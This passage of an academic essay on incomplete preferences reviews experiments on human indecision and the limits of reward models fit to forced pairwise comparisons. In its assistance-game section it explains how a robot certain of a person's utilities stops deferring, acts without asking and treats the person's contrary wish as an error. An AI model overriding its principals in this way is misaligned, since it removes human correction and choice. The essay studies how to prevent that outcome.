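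To rebut Gustafsson with a history-dependent rule that rejects separability, we had to say that it is irrational to take A⁻ after giving up A, which is a difficult claim about reasons. But the prediction fails if some capable systems avoid A⁻ in such cases, whether or not anything requires them to. To do that, a system needs only a record of the options it has declined, or a plan it keeps to. A system with neither could keep trading from A to B⁻, then to A⁻⁻, and so on down, because there is a gap between each option and the next. Its designers would have a strong motive to fix this, but completing its preferences is only one way to do so.

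As a prediction, Wentworth and Lorell's argument is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't rely on separability. If a system plans far ahead under risk and judges its plans by their expected results, its choices should come to resemble those of a system with a single utility function. This matters for proposals to give artificial agents gaps on purpose. But the prediction would fail for a system that treats each task separately, or whose gaps lie between outcomes it never trades off under risk.

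## Experiments on people's choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it was a question of fact how often people have gaps in their preferences. Economists have tried to answer it with experiments, mostly in the past twenty years or so. These gaps are hard to detect in an ordinary experiment because it makes people choose. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that someone who can't rank two options but has to take one will take an option that a person with complete preferences might also have taken.

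Experimenters therefore look for other signs that a person's ranking has gaps, and the easiest to find is inconsistent choice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But a person with a complete ranking who sometimes makes mistakes would also choose inconsistently.

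Systematic changes are harder to dismiss. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study in which people considered two hypothetical programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent gave answers implying that they preferred the complete clean-up.

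Cailloux and Destercke's definition requires a preference to stay the same when irrelevant features of the context change, so they count this as evidence of incompleteness. A defender of completeness can reply that people do have a ranking and that one of the two methods distorts it. That reply would be more convincing if we could tell which method distorts the ranking.

### Paying to postpone

Danan's solution was to let people postpone a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Participants came to two sessions and could commit to an option at the first or wait until the second. Danan assumed that someone has a gap between two options if and only if they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either one now.

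Someone who is indifferent might postpone a choice for no particular reason, so the experimenters added a small bonus for committing at once, enough to break a tie. Some participants postponed anyway. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) concluded in *Are preferences complete?* that preferences were "significantly incomplete". The effect was about the same size across lotteries of different riskiness.

The bonus rules out indifference as a reason for waiting, but not a wish to keep one's options open. Someone might slightly prefer the sure gain today but expect to know by the second session whether they need the money soon. They could then have a good reason to wait even if they had a complete ranking at both sessions.

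The design can also miss gaps in a person's ranking, so a refusal to pay for more time is not evidence that the ranking is complete. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) describes people who don't expect a gap ever to close. Waiting is no use to them, and they might prefer not to have the choice at all. The extreme case is Sophie, the prisoner in William Styron's novel who has to choose which of her two children will die.

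Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a plan for a more detailed experiment. Participants would work through lists of choices between lotteries and could defer some of them. The choices a participant deferred in a list would give a range of utilities for an option instead of a single number.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Another sign of a gap in people's rankings is that they let a coin decide. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), Cettolin and Riedl gave 55 people at Maastricht University 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour won them €15, and the other colour won nothing. Everyone knew the mix in Urn A, which ranged from all red to all black in steps of five balls across the choices. The mix in Urn B stayed the same, and only the colleague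 who had filled and sealed the urn knew what it was.

In each row, participants could choose Urn A, choose Urn B or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair chance device picked for them. One randomly drawn row determined their payment.

This experiment applies the small-improvement argument. Five more winning balls make Urn A better, so a person with complete preferences should be indifferent in at most one row. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who made a plainly bad choice in the first or last row, such as taking nothing for certain over Urn B, though including them gave similar results. Of the other 35, 17 left the choice to chance at least twice, and more than a third of the 35 did so at least three times.

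Letting chance decide three times is hard to explain even with Luce's threshold for noticing differences, because two noticeable improvements in a row should settle the comparison with Urn B.

Cettolin and Riedl also tested several other explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People treat middling probabilities as nearly the same | Estimate this tendency for each person from 33 lotteries | Strong enough for only 3 of the 17 |
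| Mistakes, or differences too small to notice | 50 new people choose between Urn A and a sure €7.50 | 90 per cent of the 40 analysed used chance at most once |
| People use chance to avoid regret | The same experiment | Regret should have led to repeated use here too |
| The result depends on equal prizes | 53 new people, with a €20 prize for Urn B | About 60 per cent of the 38 analysed used chance at least twice |

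The last experiment also tested a more specific prediction about which rows people can't rank. Suppose someone thinks that between 33 and 47 per cent of the balls in Urn B are winners. With equal prizes, they can't rank the urns when Urn A's chance of winning is 35, 40 or 45 per cent. If Urn B pays €20, Urn A must win more often to match it, so they can't rank the urns in the rows from 45 to 60 per cent.

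People used chance more at 55 and 60 per cent when the prize was higher. The average number of uses also rose, from 2.1 to 2.6, but this increase was not statistically significant.

One serious alternative explanation remained: someone with complete preferences might like a coin toss between a known and an unknown urn, perhaps as a hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate the two explanations. Of the people who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as expected if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as expected if they liked randomizing. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern, so the clearest evidence of incomplete preferences comes from roughly a quarter of all participants.

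These people lacked a ranking of the urns, although they could rank the outcomes, €15 and nothing, like the chooser in Bewley's model. The gaps almost disappeared when a sure payment replaced Urn B.

People sometimes randomize even when all the probabilities are known. Cettolin and Riedl discuss experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who showed that people who choose unpredictably may do so on purpose. One possible explanation is that they have several utility functions and don't know which to maximize, in which case they may strictly prefer a coin toss to either option.

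Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker had people choose twice between vouchers, with a known probability that each choice would count. Some people chose a different voucher each time, which amounted to randomizing, and more people randomized when the experimenters openly offered that option. Dwenger and her co-authors attributed this to a wish to avoid responsibility and regret. Neither study can easily rule out the other's explanation, because someone with a gap in their preferences and someone who dreads being responsible may both choose to randomize.

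*Difficult Decisions* works out limits on how people could behave under very general kinds of complete preferences, rather than testing rival theories one at a time. In the experiment, choices that violated expected utility usually fell outside those limits too, and they tended to occur alongside deliberate randomization.

### Declining to choose and declining to rank

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with real goods. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could pay a small cost to defer. When people in the second group chose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's. A model in which people have incomplete preferences, and choose an option only if they prefer it to all the others, also fitted the second group's choices and deferrals better than standard rational choice did.

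We would expect some of this gain in consistency even if everyone had a complete ranking, because people make most of their mistakes between options that are nearly tied, and deferring removes those cases. But someone who is close to a tie loses little by taking either option, so they would have little reason to pay to avoid choosing unless they found deciding tiring or unpleasant. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the explanation that people simply make errors than against the explanation that they dislike deciding.

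Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people more directly. They had people rank gambles for money, estimated their preferences from the rankings, and paid them according to what the estimates predicted they would choose in questions they had not seen. Anyone who made up a ranking risked getting a gamble they didn't want. Nielsen and Rigotti did not pick at random whenever someone reported having no ranking, because experimenters who do that may be measuring a taste for randomizing.

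About 40 per cent of participants reported that they could not rank some gambles, though infrequently. The rate was similar for people with precise and imprecise beliefs, and also when everyone knew the probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that these failures to rank came more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. When they forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and preference reversals. Counting such indirect signs, they find evidence of incompleteness in up to 98 per cent of participants.

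The 40 per cent figure seems much safer to rely on than the other. Two forced choices may contradict each other because of a gap in the person's ranking, but they may also do so because of inattention, and nearly everyone is inattentive at some point in a long experiment.

Nielsen and Rigotti's result is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's, because Cettolin and Riedl found hardly any gaps when people knew the probabilities. Danan and Ziegelmeyer did find gaps, using much the same comparison between lotteries and sure amounts. The methods may differ in how large a gap must be to be detected. A coin toss gives an undecided person neither time nor information, so someone mildly torn between a lottery and €7.50 may just pick one. Cettolin and Riedl think their method probably misses some gaps for this reason.

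### Reversals and circles in portfolio choices

Another approach is to collect many forced choices from each person and check whether any ranking could have produced them all. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from an experiment published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew that one particular account had a 1/3 chance of paying out, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. Prices varied from round to round, and participants were paid for one round drawn at random. In a parallel experiment, 168 people did the same task knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance.

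People can contradict themselves in two ways here. The following examples assume a budget of 100 and accounts X, Y and Z:

| Pattern | Round | Prices of X, Y and Z | Bought | Affordable, with money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 50 X | 50 Y |
| | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 50 Y | 50 X |
| Circle | 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 50 X | 50 Y |
| | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 50 Y | 50 Z |
| | 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 50 Z | 50 X |

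The reversal violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Dembo and colleagues count such reversals as failures of completeness because, under their assumptions, a person who always picks the best option on a complete ranking never makes one, even if the ranking is intransitive.

No two rounds in the circle conflict. For example, the person passed up 50 Y for 50 X in round 1, but could not have afforded 50 X in round 2. A complete ranking could produce these choices only if it were intransitive. The circle violates only the generalized axiom, GARP, which forbids circles of any length. With two accounts, any data that violate one axiom also violate the other, so the experiment needed three.

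| | Some chances unknown | All chances known |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of WARP violations | 4 | 4 |
| Median number of GARP violations | 10 | 7 |
| Median cut in budgets needed to remove all violations | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Of the 154 people, 20 never contradicted themselves, and the other 134 each violated WARP at least once. Only 25 people had at least one circle without a reversal. Dembo and colleagues conclude that most people departed only slightly from a complete and transitive ranking, but that these departures reflect incompleteness as well as intransitivity.

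Gaps could produce reversals. Let X and Y be the two accounts with unknown chances, and suppose someone thinks X's chance is anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. In round 1 of the reversal, they can buy 50 X or 100 Y. If X's chance is 1/2 and Y's is 1/6, 50 X has the higher expected payoff (25 to about 17). If X's chance is 1/6 and Y's is 1/2, 100 Y does (50 to about 8). They have a gap between the two options, so they may buy X in round 1 and, for the same reason, Y in round 2.

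But there were about as many reversals when people knew the chances, so gaps in belief probably didn't cause most of them. The remaining explanations are unsettled attitudes to risk, which would fit Nielsen and Rigotti's findings, and plain error. Someone with a complete ranking can also violate WARP by clicking slightly away from their favourite point on a graph, and the small budget cuts are what we would expect from such errors. So WARP violations show that people were not perfectly maximizing a complete ranking, but don't show that they lacked one.

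*Ever since Ellsberg* is mostly about ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown chances. Expected utility with equal chances could account for the choices of 28.6 per cent of people if their budgets were cut by less than a tenth. If people could also act as though the unknown chances varied from round to round, it could account for the choices of 68.2 per cent. The improvement was smaller for simulated people who made random errors than for real people, so the aversion seems genuine.

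A person can be averse to ambiguity and still rank every pair of options. In one model that Dembo and colleagues test, people give a fixed weight to the worse of the two uncertain payoffs and the remaining weight to the better one. This assigns a single number to every option, so the ranking is complete. The model did better than any model with fixed, equal chances for 42.9 per cent of people and worse for 44.8 per cent.

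### Deferral, the status quo and decoys

Outside these experiments, people put off decisions, stick with what they have, and change their choices when someone adds an option that nobody wants. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) shows that a single rule could produce all three behaviors in people with incomplete preferences. Under this rule, they choose an option only if they prefer no available option to it *and* prefer it to at least one other. If no option meets both conditions, they defer, or take any option if they have to choose.

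In the careers example, the person with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers A⁺ to A but can't rank B against either. The rule then has these results:

| Available careers | Current career | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺, B | None | Defer, or take either if forced |
| A⁺, A, B | None | Take A⁺ |
| A, B | A | Keep A |
| A⁺, A, B | A | Switch to A⁺ |

The second row is the decoy effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto first reported in 1982. Nobody would take A when A⁺ is available, but adding A to the menu means that A⁺ now beats something, while B still beats nothing. Sen's rule can't explain this because it permits B in both of the first two rows. Gerasimou's rule also explains why the effect is stronger when people may defer, as Dhar and Simonson found in 2003. Under this rule, people who may defer never take A⁺ from the first menu, whereas people who must choose sometimes do.

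The first and third rows are easy to confuse. Someone without insurance who can't rank two policies, and so buys neither, is deferring. Someone who already holds one of the policies and keeps it because they can't rank the other above it shows status quo bias. (The rule for keeping a current option comes from Bewley.)

Gerasimou also warns against treating "choose nothing" as another option. Suppose Eve prefers w to x and y, can't rank w against z, and takes only what she prefers to everything else on offer. She takes w from a menu of w, x and y, but takes nothing from a menu of w and z. If we record "nothing" as an option, she seems to prefer w to nothing and then nothing to w, even though her preferences haven't changed.

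The three effects are not strong evidence for the rule. It implies that people will always choose the better version when there is a decoy, but decoys only make them more likely to. The effects also have other explanations. For example, a person who wants to be able to justify their choice might favour A⁺ because it clearly beats A, even if they have a complete ranking in which A⁺ and B are nearly tied.

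Gerasimou's rule reduces to ordinary utility maximization when preferences are complete, which suggests a better test. If gaps in a person's preferences cause the three effects, all three should appear for the same pairs of options, and none should appear for pairs that the person can rank.

### No ranking, an unknown ranking, or a dislike of deciding

Someone who pays to wait or tosses a coin may have no ranking, may have one without knowing what it is, or may just hate making the decision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) quotes an interview with a participant who had to decide who should receive a kidney. One patient would live ten more years and had a dependent, and the other would live twenty more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

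The paper treats this as a sign of moral conflict with no clear decision, which is a natural reading. But distress alone is weak evidence of a gap in someone's ranking, because a person could be quite sure that the parent should have the kidney and still sleep badly.

Better experiments could partly separate these explanations. People who only dislike deciding should be able to report which option they prefer if someone else will make the decision. They also have little reason to pay for a delay if they must still decide later. People who don't know their own ranking should settle on stable answers after enough time or experience with the options.

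Even stable answers would not show that a person had the ranking from the start. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them. Such a person might form a preference during a week's thought and then give the same answer every time. An experimenter who saw only the later answers could not tell whether the person had formed the preference that week or discovered one they already had.

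These findings don't settle whether the outcomes themselves are ranked. Some people couldn't choose between urns even though the ranking of outcomes was obvious. Cailloux and Destercke describe the opposite case, a recruiter whose past choices may have been perfectly consistent. Looking back, the recruiter finds a bias against candidates from a particular social group and so does not accept those choices as a guide to which candidates were better. On Rabinowicz's account of value, there could be gaps in the ranking of outcomes by value even if people's preferences were complete.

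Experiments give the most direct evidence about value when that value depends on the person's own response, as with Chang's cups of coffee and tea. Most experiments so far have used lotteries and money instead.

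## Learning a goal from human comparisons

Many AI systems get their goals from choices much like those in these experiments. To train a language model, a developer often shows people, called annotators, two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If annotators have to pick an answer even when they can't rank the two, their pick looks just like a preference.

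It makes sense to ask people for comparisons instead of marks because comparisons can be easier to give. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that someone may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x) for the score of answer x. Then:

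P(x chosen over y) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If x scores 1 higher, it is 73 per cent, and if x scores 2 higher, it is 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

The developer starts with a neural network that produces more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared.

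The difference between two of these scores reflects how predictably people choose one answer over the other, not which gambles they would accept, so the scores are not von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, though they look similar. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the one without it, and the model will give them very different scores even though the mistake hardly matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

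### What a single score leaves out

Like any single utility function, a reward model of this kind gives a complete ranking, even if the annotators think some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. The formula allows for unpredictable choices, but it treats them as a sign that two scores are close.

Suppose annotators compare careers A, A⁺ and B, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. They split evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B, but 90 per cent choose A⁺ over A. No set of scores fits all three results. The best fit puts B halfway between A and A⁺ and predicts that 76 per cent will choose A⁺ over A, 64 per cent will choose A⁺ over B, and 64 per cent will choose B over A. It therefore understates the preference for A⁺ over A and predicts a preference in the other two pairs, where the annotators were evenly split. Collecting more comparisons with the same proportions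 would not change these predictions.

An even split between A and B can have several causes, and further questions would help to tell them apart:

| Cause of the even split | A⁺ against A | A⁺ against B | The same person, asked again about A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Nearly all choose A⁺ | Nearly all choose A⁺ | May switch |
| A gap | Nearly all choose A⁺ | Many still choose B | May switch |
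| Careless answers | Many choose A | Many still choose B | May switch |
| Disagreement between annotators | Nearly all choose A⁺ | Many still choose B | Repeats their answer |

Even these questions can mislead, because someone who chooses the more secure career whenever they can't rank two careers will look like someone who prefers security. If a dataset contains only one choice per person between A and B, all four causes look the same.

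*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that people may favour a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. These biases towards length and confidence can make annotators' choices lopsided when they should be evenly split.

### When a robot should ask

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forced choices can also make a system less likely to ask people what they want. The paper uses an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied earlier. In this game, a robot's only aim is to maximize a person's utility. The person knows their utility function, but the robot has to learn it from the person's choices.

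The robot is choosing whether to take an action that would replace the status quo. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose that, as far as the robot can tell, the action is equally likely to be 10 better or 10 worse than the status quo. Acting at once and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, they will allow the action only when it is better, so deferring to them is worth 5 on average.

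Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is 10 better, and the person makes the wrong decision 16 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 8.4, so the robot doesn't ask. If the robot is uncertain and the person makes mistakes at the same rate, deferring is worth 3.4, and the robot goes back to asking.

Benavoli and his co-authors prove the general result:

| | Robot certain of the person's utilities | Robot uncertain |
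|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the numbers |

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. Robots that also kept track of how uncertain the estimate was sometimes did. (All this assumes that asking is free. If it has a cost, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the person never errs.)

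### How a gap comes to look like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who has two utility functions instead of one. For example, one might measure how interesting a career is and the other how secure it is. If one option scores higher on the first utility but lower on the second, the person can't rank the two options. When the person has to choose anyway, they combine the utilities using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next.

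In the model, the weight on the first utility comes from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. It has a mean t and a strength s, and a greater strength means less variation. Suppose x is ahead of y by d₁ on the first utility and by d₂ on the second, where either number may be negative. If s is large, then:

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

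Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. For A⁺ (11, 1) against B (0, 10), with a mean weight of 0.5 and a strength of 100:

1. A⁺ is ahead by 11 on interest and behind by 9 on security, so d₁ = 11 and d₂ = −9.
2. The average advantage of A⁺ is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.
3. τ is the square root of 0.25/100, which is 0.05, and |d₁ − d₂| is 20, so the denominator is also 1.
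4. The probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

We can check this without the formula. A⁺ has the higher total whenever the weight on interest is above 0.45, which is one standard deviation below the mean weight. So the person chooses A⁺ about 84 per cent of the time, although they have no ranking of the two careers.

A robot that assumes a single utility function would infer that this person prefers A⁺ and chooses B by mistake 16 per cent of the time. If the robot is also certain of its estimate, the earlier result implies that it will never defer to them. It would give them A⁺ without asking and treat any wish for B as an error.

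The person's choices contain evidence of the gap. At a weight of 0.5, A⁺ has a total of 6, and A and B each have 5. Someone with that complete ranking, who made errors of the same typical size in every comparison, would choose A⁺ over A as often as over B. The person in the model chooses A⁺ over B 84 per cent of the time but always chooses A⁺ over A, because A⁺ beats A at every weight. A robot could detect this pattern if its designers allowed the amount of apparent error to differ between pairs, which the standard Bradley–Terry model does not allow.

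How much a small improvement changes the person's choices depends on how much the weight varies. At a strength of 10, the formula gives only a 62 per cent probability of choosing A⁺ over B. The gap is the same in both cases, so we can't read its size directly from how often people choose each option when they have to pick one.

### Would uncertainty be enough?

A defender of a single score can reply that the robot only needs to remain uncertain about what that score is. Benavoli and colleagues' own result is compatible with this reply, because an uncertain robot may defer even to a person who seems to make mistakes.

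As data accumulate, the robot becomes more certain about a score, even if the gap in the person's ranking remains. After thousands of forced choices, the robot could be practically certain that the average weight is 0.5 and that A⁺ is therefore worth 1 more than B. It would then stop asking, though the person would be no closer to having a ranking. To stay uncertain for the right reason, the robot would have to treat the weight itself as unsettled, which would mean using more than one score.

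This is a good answer in principle, but I'm not sure how much it matters in practice. A system that constantly receives new requests may never have enough data about any one of them to become so certain.

### Letting people say "cannot compare"

Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting people report that they can't compare two options. The robot then learns both utilities and ranks one action above another only if the first dominates the second, without trading one utility off against the other. A person who never errs no longer looks error-prone to the robot, and no other action dominates deferring to that person, whether or not the robot is certain.

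A simulation suggests that a robot could learn two utilities in this way. An artificial chooser could keep one option or both. For example, it kept both when one had utilities of 9.1 and 8.88 and the other had utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, because each was higher on one utility. The learning method recovered both utility functions from 100 such choices, except for transformations that don't change any of the choices. But the artificial chooser was perfectly consistent, and human annotators are not.

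The proof shows that deferring is never dominated, which is weaker than showing that it is always optimal. Suppose a person has career B, and a robot that knows both of the person's utilities could move them to A⁺. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who is asked keeps the status quo unless the alternative is better, so if the robot defers, the person stays with B. If it acts without asking, the person gets A⁺. Neither result dominates the other, so acting without asking is undominated too. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position remains undecided and takes no action. That rule seems sensible, but it doesn't follow from dominance, so the designers would have to add it.

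The extra answer also doesn't help if the person makes real mistakes, because a robot that is certain of both utilities still never defers to the person. The analysis assumes that the person and the robot have the same beliefs about the world, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail without this assumption.

Finally, people may say "cannot compare" when two options are too close to tell apart, as with Luce's cups of coffee. Benavoli and colleagues model this case separately, with one utility function and a threshold. A robot that receives the label has to work out whether the person found the options incomparable or just couldn't tell them apart.

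### Ties in recent datasets

Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because annotators generally can't report that two answers are incomparable. Some recent projects offer more than two labels, but the extra labels don't clearly identify incomparable answers.

In an audit of model answers, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators choose either answer, "tie" if both were equally good, or "both bad / cannot judge". An annotator who understands two good answers but can't rank them has no obvious label to choose. In a similar check, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used one "tie" label both for answers of comparable quality and for pairs in which neither answer was clearly better, so the label doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in the annotator's ranking.

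How developers use ties matters as much as whether they collect them. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, notes that the standard Bradley–Terry method discards ties. It adds a penalty for giving different scores to two good videos, so that the video generator has fewer accidentally high scores to exploit. This is reasonable if the videos are equally good. If they are not, the penalty still pushes their scores together, so a slight improvement to either should make it the winner.

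*EditReward* (2025) comes closest to treating a tie as a possible gap in the ranking. When two edited images tie overall, one may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. *EditReward* turns such a pair into two training examples with opposite labels, one favouring each image, and reports that this makes training more stable.

Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, though, the total penalty for two opposite labels on the same pair is smallest when the scores are equal, so a model with only one overall score would still learn a tie. To preserve the conflict, the model needs a separate score for each respect in which the images differ, or some other way to represent an unsettled comparison.

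A direct test would be to train one reward model on forced choices and another on the same comparisons with a separate label for pairs that people can't rank, then see which better predicts people's judgments after one option in a pair is slightly improved.

### Handing hard choices back to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes changing the systems as well as the data. She expects machines to keep making choices for people, as algorithms already do when they select news or decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She thinks machines should learn to recognize when options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person to decide. In her view, a machine may toss a coin if options are incomparable or if it is vague which is better, but never just because they are on a par.

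In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer asked Chang how much harm a machine could do by choosing for us between options that are on a par, since either choice would be reasonable. She compared the machine to well-meaning parents who decide what their child should study, where to live and whom to marry. Each decision may be a good one, but the child ends up living the parents' idea of a life. Chang thinks teaching systems to recognize hard choices will be expensive but is necessary for alignment.

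The comparison is a good reason to let people make their own decisions about careers and marriage. It is less convincing for a delivery route, because few people would feel they had lost a chance to shape their lives if someone else chose it.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to draw a stronger conclusion, that AI cannot resolve choices between options that are on a par. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything that matters to one number, and options on a par can't be represented this way. Goodman also objects to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn people's values by observing their choices. If people create some of their reasons by committing to an option, those reasons don't exist before the choice, and a machine can't infer them from earlier behaviour.

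The objection to Russell seems right within limits, though a machine could still learn which choices a person has yet to settle. The general conclusion is too strong because Goodman's argument applies only to a single objective function. The multi-utility theorem shows that a set of functions can represent gaps in a ranking, and computers can handle sets of functions.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants are good candidates, and an algorithm gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated, which means that among both men and women, 80 per cent of those who score 0.8 are good candidates, as are 20 per cent of those who score 0.2. Good male candidates then average 0.73 and good female candidates average 0.60. Someone may reasonably think that fairness requires calibration, or that it requires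 equal averages for good candidates, but Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an algorithm can't in general satisfy both.

Goodman infers that the definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. But a conflict between two definitions shows only that we have to choose between them, and one might still be better than the other.

### Trade-offs, and a jury of reward models

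Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, similarly argues that a standard engineering method doesn't identify gaps in a ranking. Instead of combining several objectives into one score, the method lists the Pareto-optimal options, those for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since only the second involves cake, but nobody finds the choice hard. Two baskets of fruit can also both be Pareto-optimal when a person is exactly indifferent between them.

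Looking for choices about which a system is unsure is also not enough to identify gaps in the ranking. When a model gives each of two options a probability of 50 per cent, it is reproducing the even split in the annotators' choices. That probability may reflect ignorance or equality as easily as a gap.

Wang suggests using several reward models that put slightly different weights on the objectives. If all the models score one option higher, the system prefers it. If they rank the options differently, the choice is hard. This is a practical use of the multi-utility representation. In the careers example, one model at each end of the range of weights would be enough. Wang does not test the idea.

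Finding the right range of weights is the difficult part, and forced choices alone are a poor guide to it. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" label would help much, because most people don't have the concept and would confuse it with uncertainty or indifference. Experts might use the label correctly, but they would not represent everyone else.

But annotators may not need the concept of incomparability. A developer could present the small-improvement argument as three comparisons instead of one, and let annotators answer "neither is better" each time. The pattern of answers would then give most of the information that an "incomparable" label would. The improvements would have to be large enough for people to notice. Testing a second improvement would help to rule out the possibility that annotators only report a preference when the difference passes some threshold.

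Wang also observes that advanced language models can already describe a choice as hard and explain why, but regards this as a prediction of what people would say rather than a real comparison of the options. The difference may not matter for Chang's purposes, because a system that could reliably predict when people have no ranking could return those choices to them. Allan McCay has proposed testing models on such choices, with something like a Turing test for incommensurability.

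### Systems that have to act

A self-driving car can't stop and consult its passengers every time safety conflicts with comfort. Wang thinks that handing every hard choice to people would defeat the purpose of such systems and could be dangerous, and that much the same is probably true of automated trading. Older computer programs have also made choices for people for decades without recognizing gaps, and few people complained.

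This is a serious objection to stopping during a choice, but people can also make the hard choice in advance. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives very sick patients more equal access, but it increases transport times and the risk of damage. The researchers used the simulations to rule out rules that were worse in every respect, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once they choose a rule, an algorithm can rank the patients as soon as a liver arrives.

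The algorithm's ranking then has no gaps, but people have decided how to fill them. Designers of self-driving cars already do something like this when they set the weights for safety, comfort and speed. According to Wang, they choose the weights for practical reasons and nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgment, so whoever settles the trade-off may not realize there was a hard choice to make.

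If a system has no time to ask and no rule to follow, it can pick at random or change its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang thinks a random pick is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for every serious choice. Changing its objectives would be closer to how people resolve hard choices, but Wang doesn't think current systems can do this as people do. If they could, we would have to worry about what else they might change.

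### Is parity too hard to compute?

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, raise a practical problem for Chang's proposal. Because parity isn't transitive, they infer that a system could not work out whether two items are on a par from facts about each item separately, as it can work out who is taller from two people's heights. The training data would have to label pairs of items, which would make the dataset hugely complex, since a thousand items form 499,500 pairs.

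Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry is too pessimistic if the gaps come from unsettled weights. In the careers example, two totals for each career are enough to work out every gap, so a thousand careers would need two thousand numbers. The relation between the careers is still not transitive, but the system computes it from facts about each career. The worry is more serious if no small set of scores explains which pairs people can't rank.

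Another part of Chang's proposal seems harder to carry out. She wants machines to wait for a person when options are on a par, but allows them to toss a coin when options are incomparable or when it is vague which is better. The two totals show a gap but not its cause, and annotators who can't rank A and B can't be expected to know the cause when philosophers still disagree about it. A system could avoid the problem by returning the important gaps to people, whatever their cause.

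## Artificial agents: measured preferences and deliberate gaps

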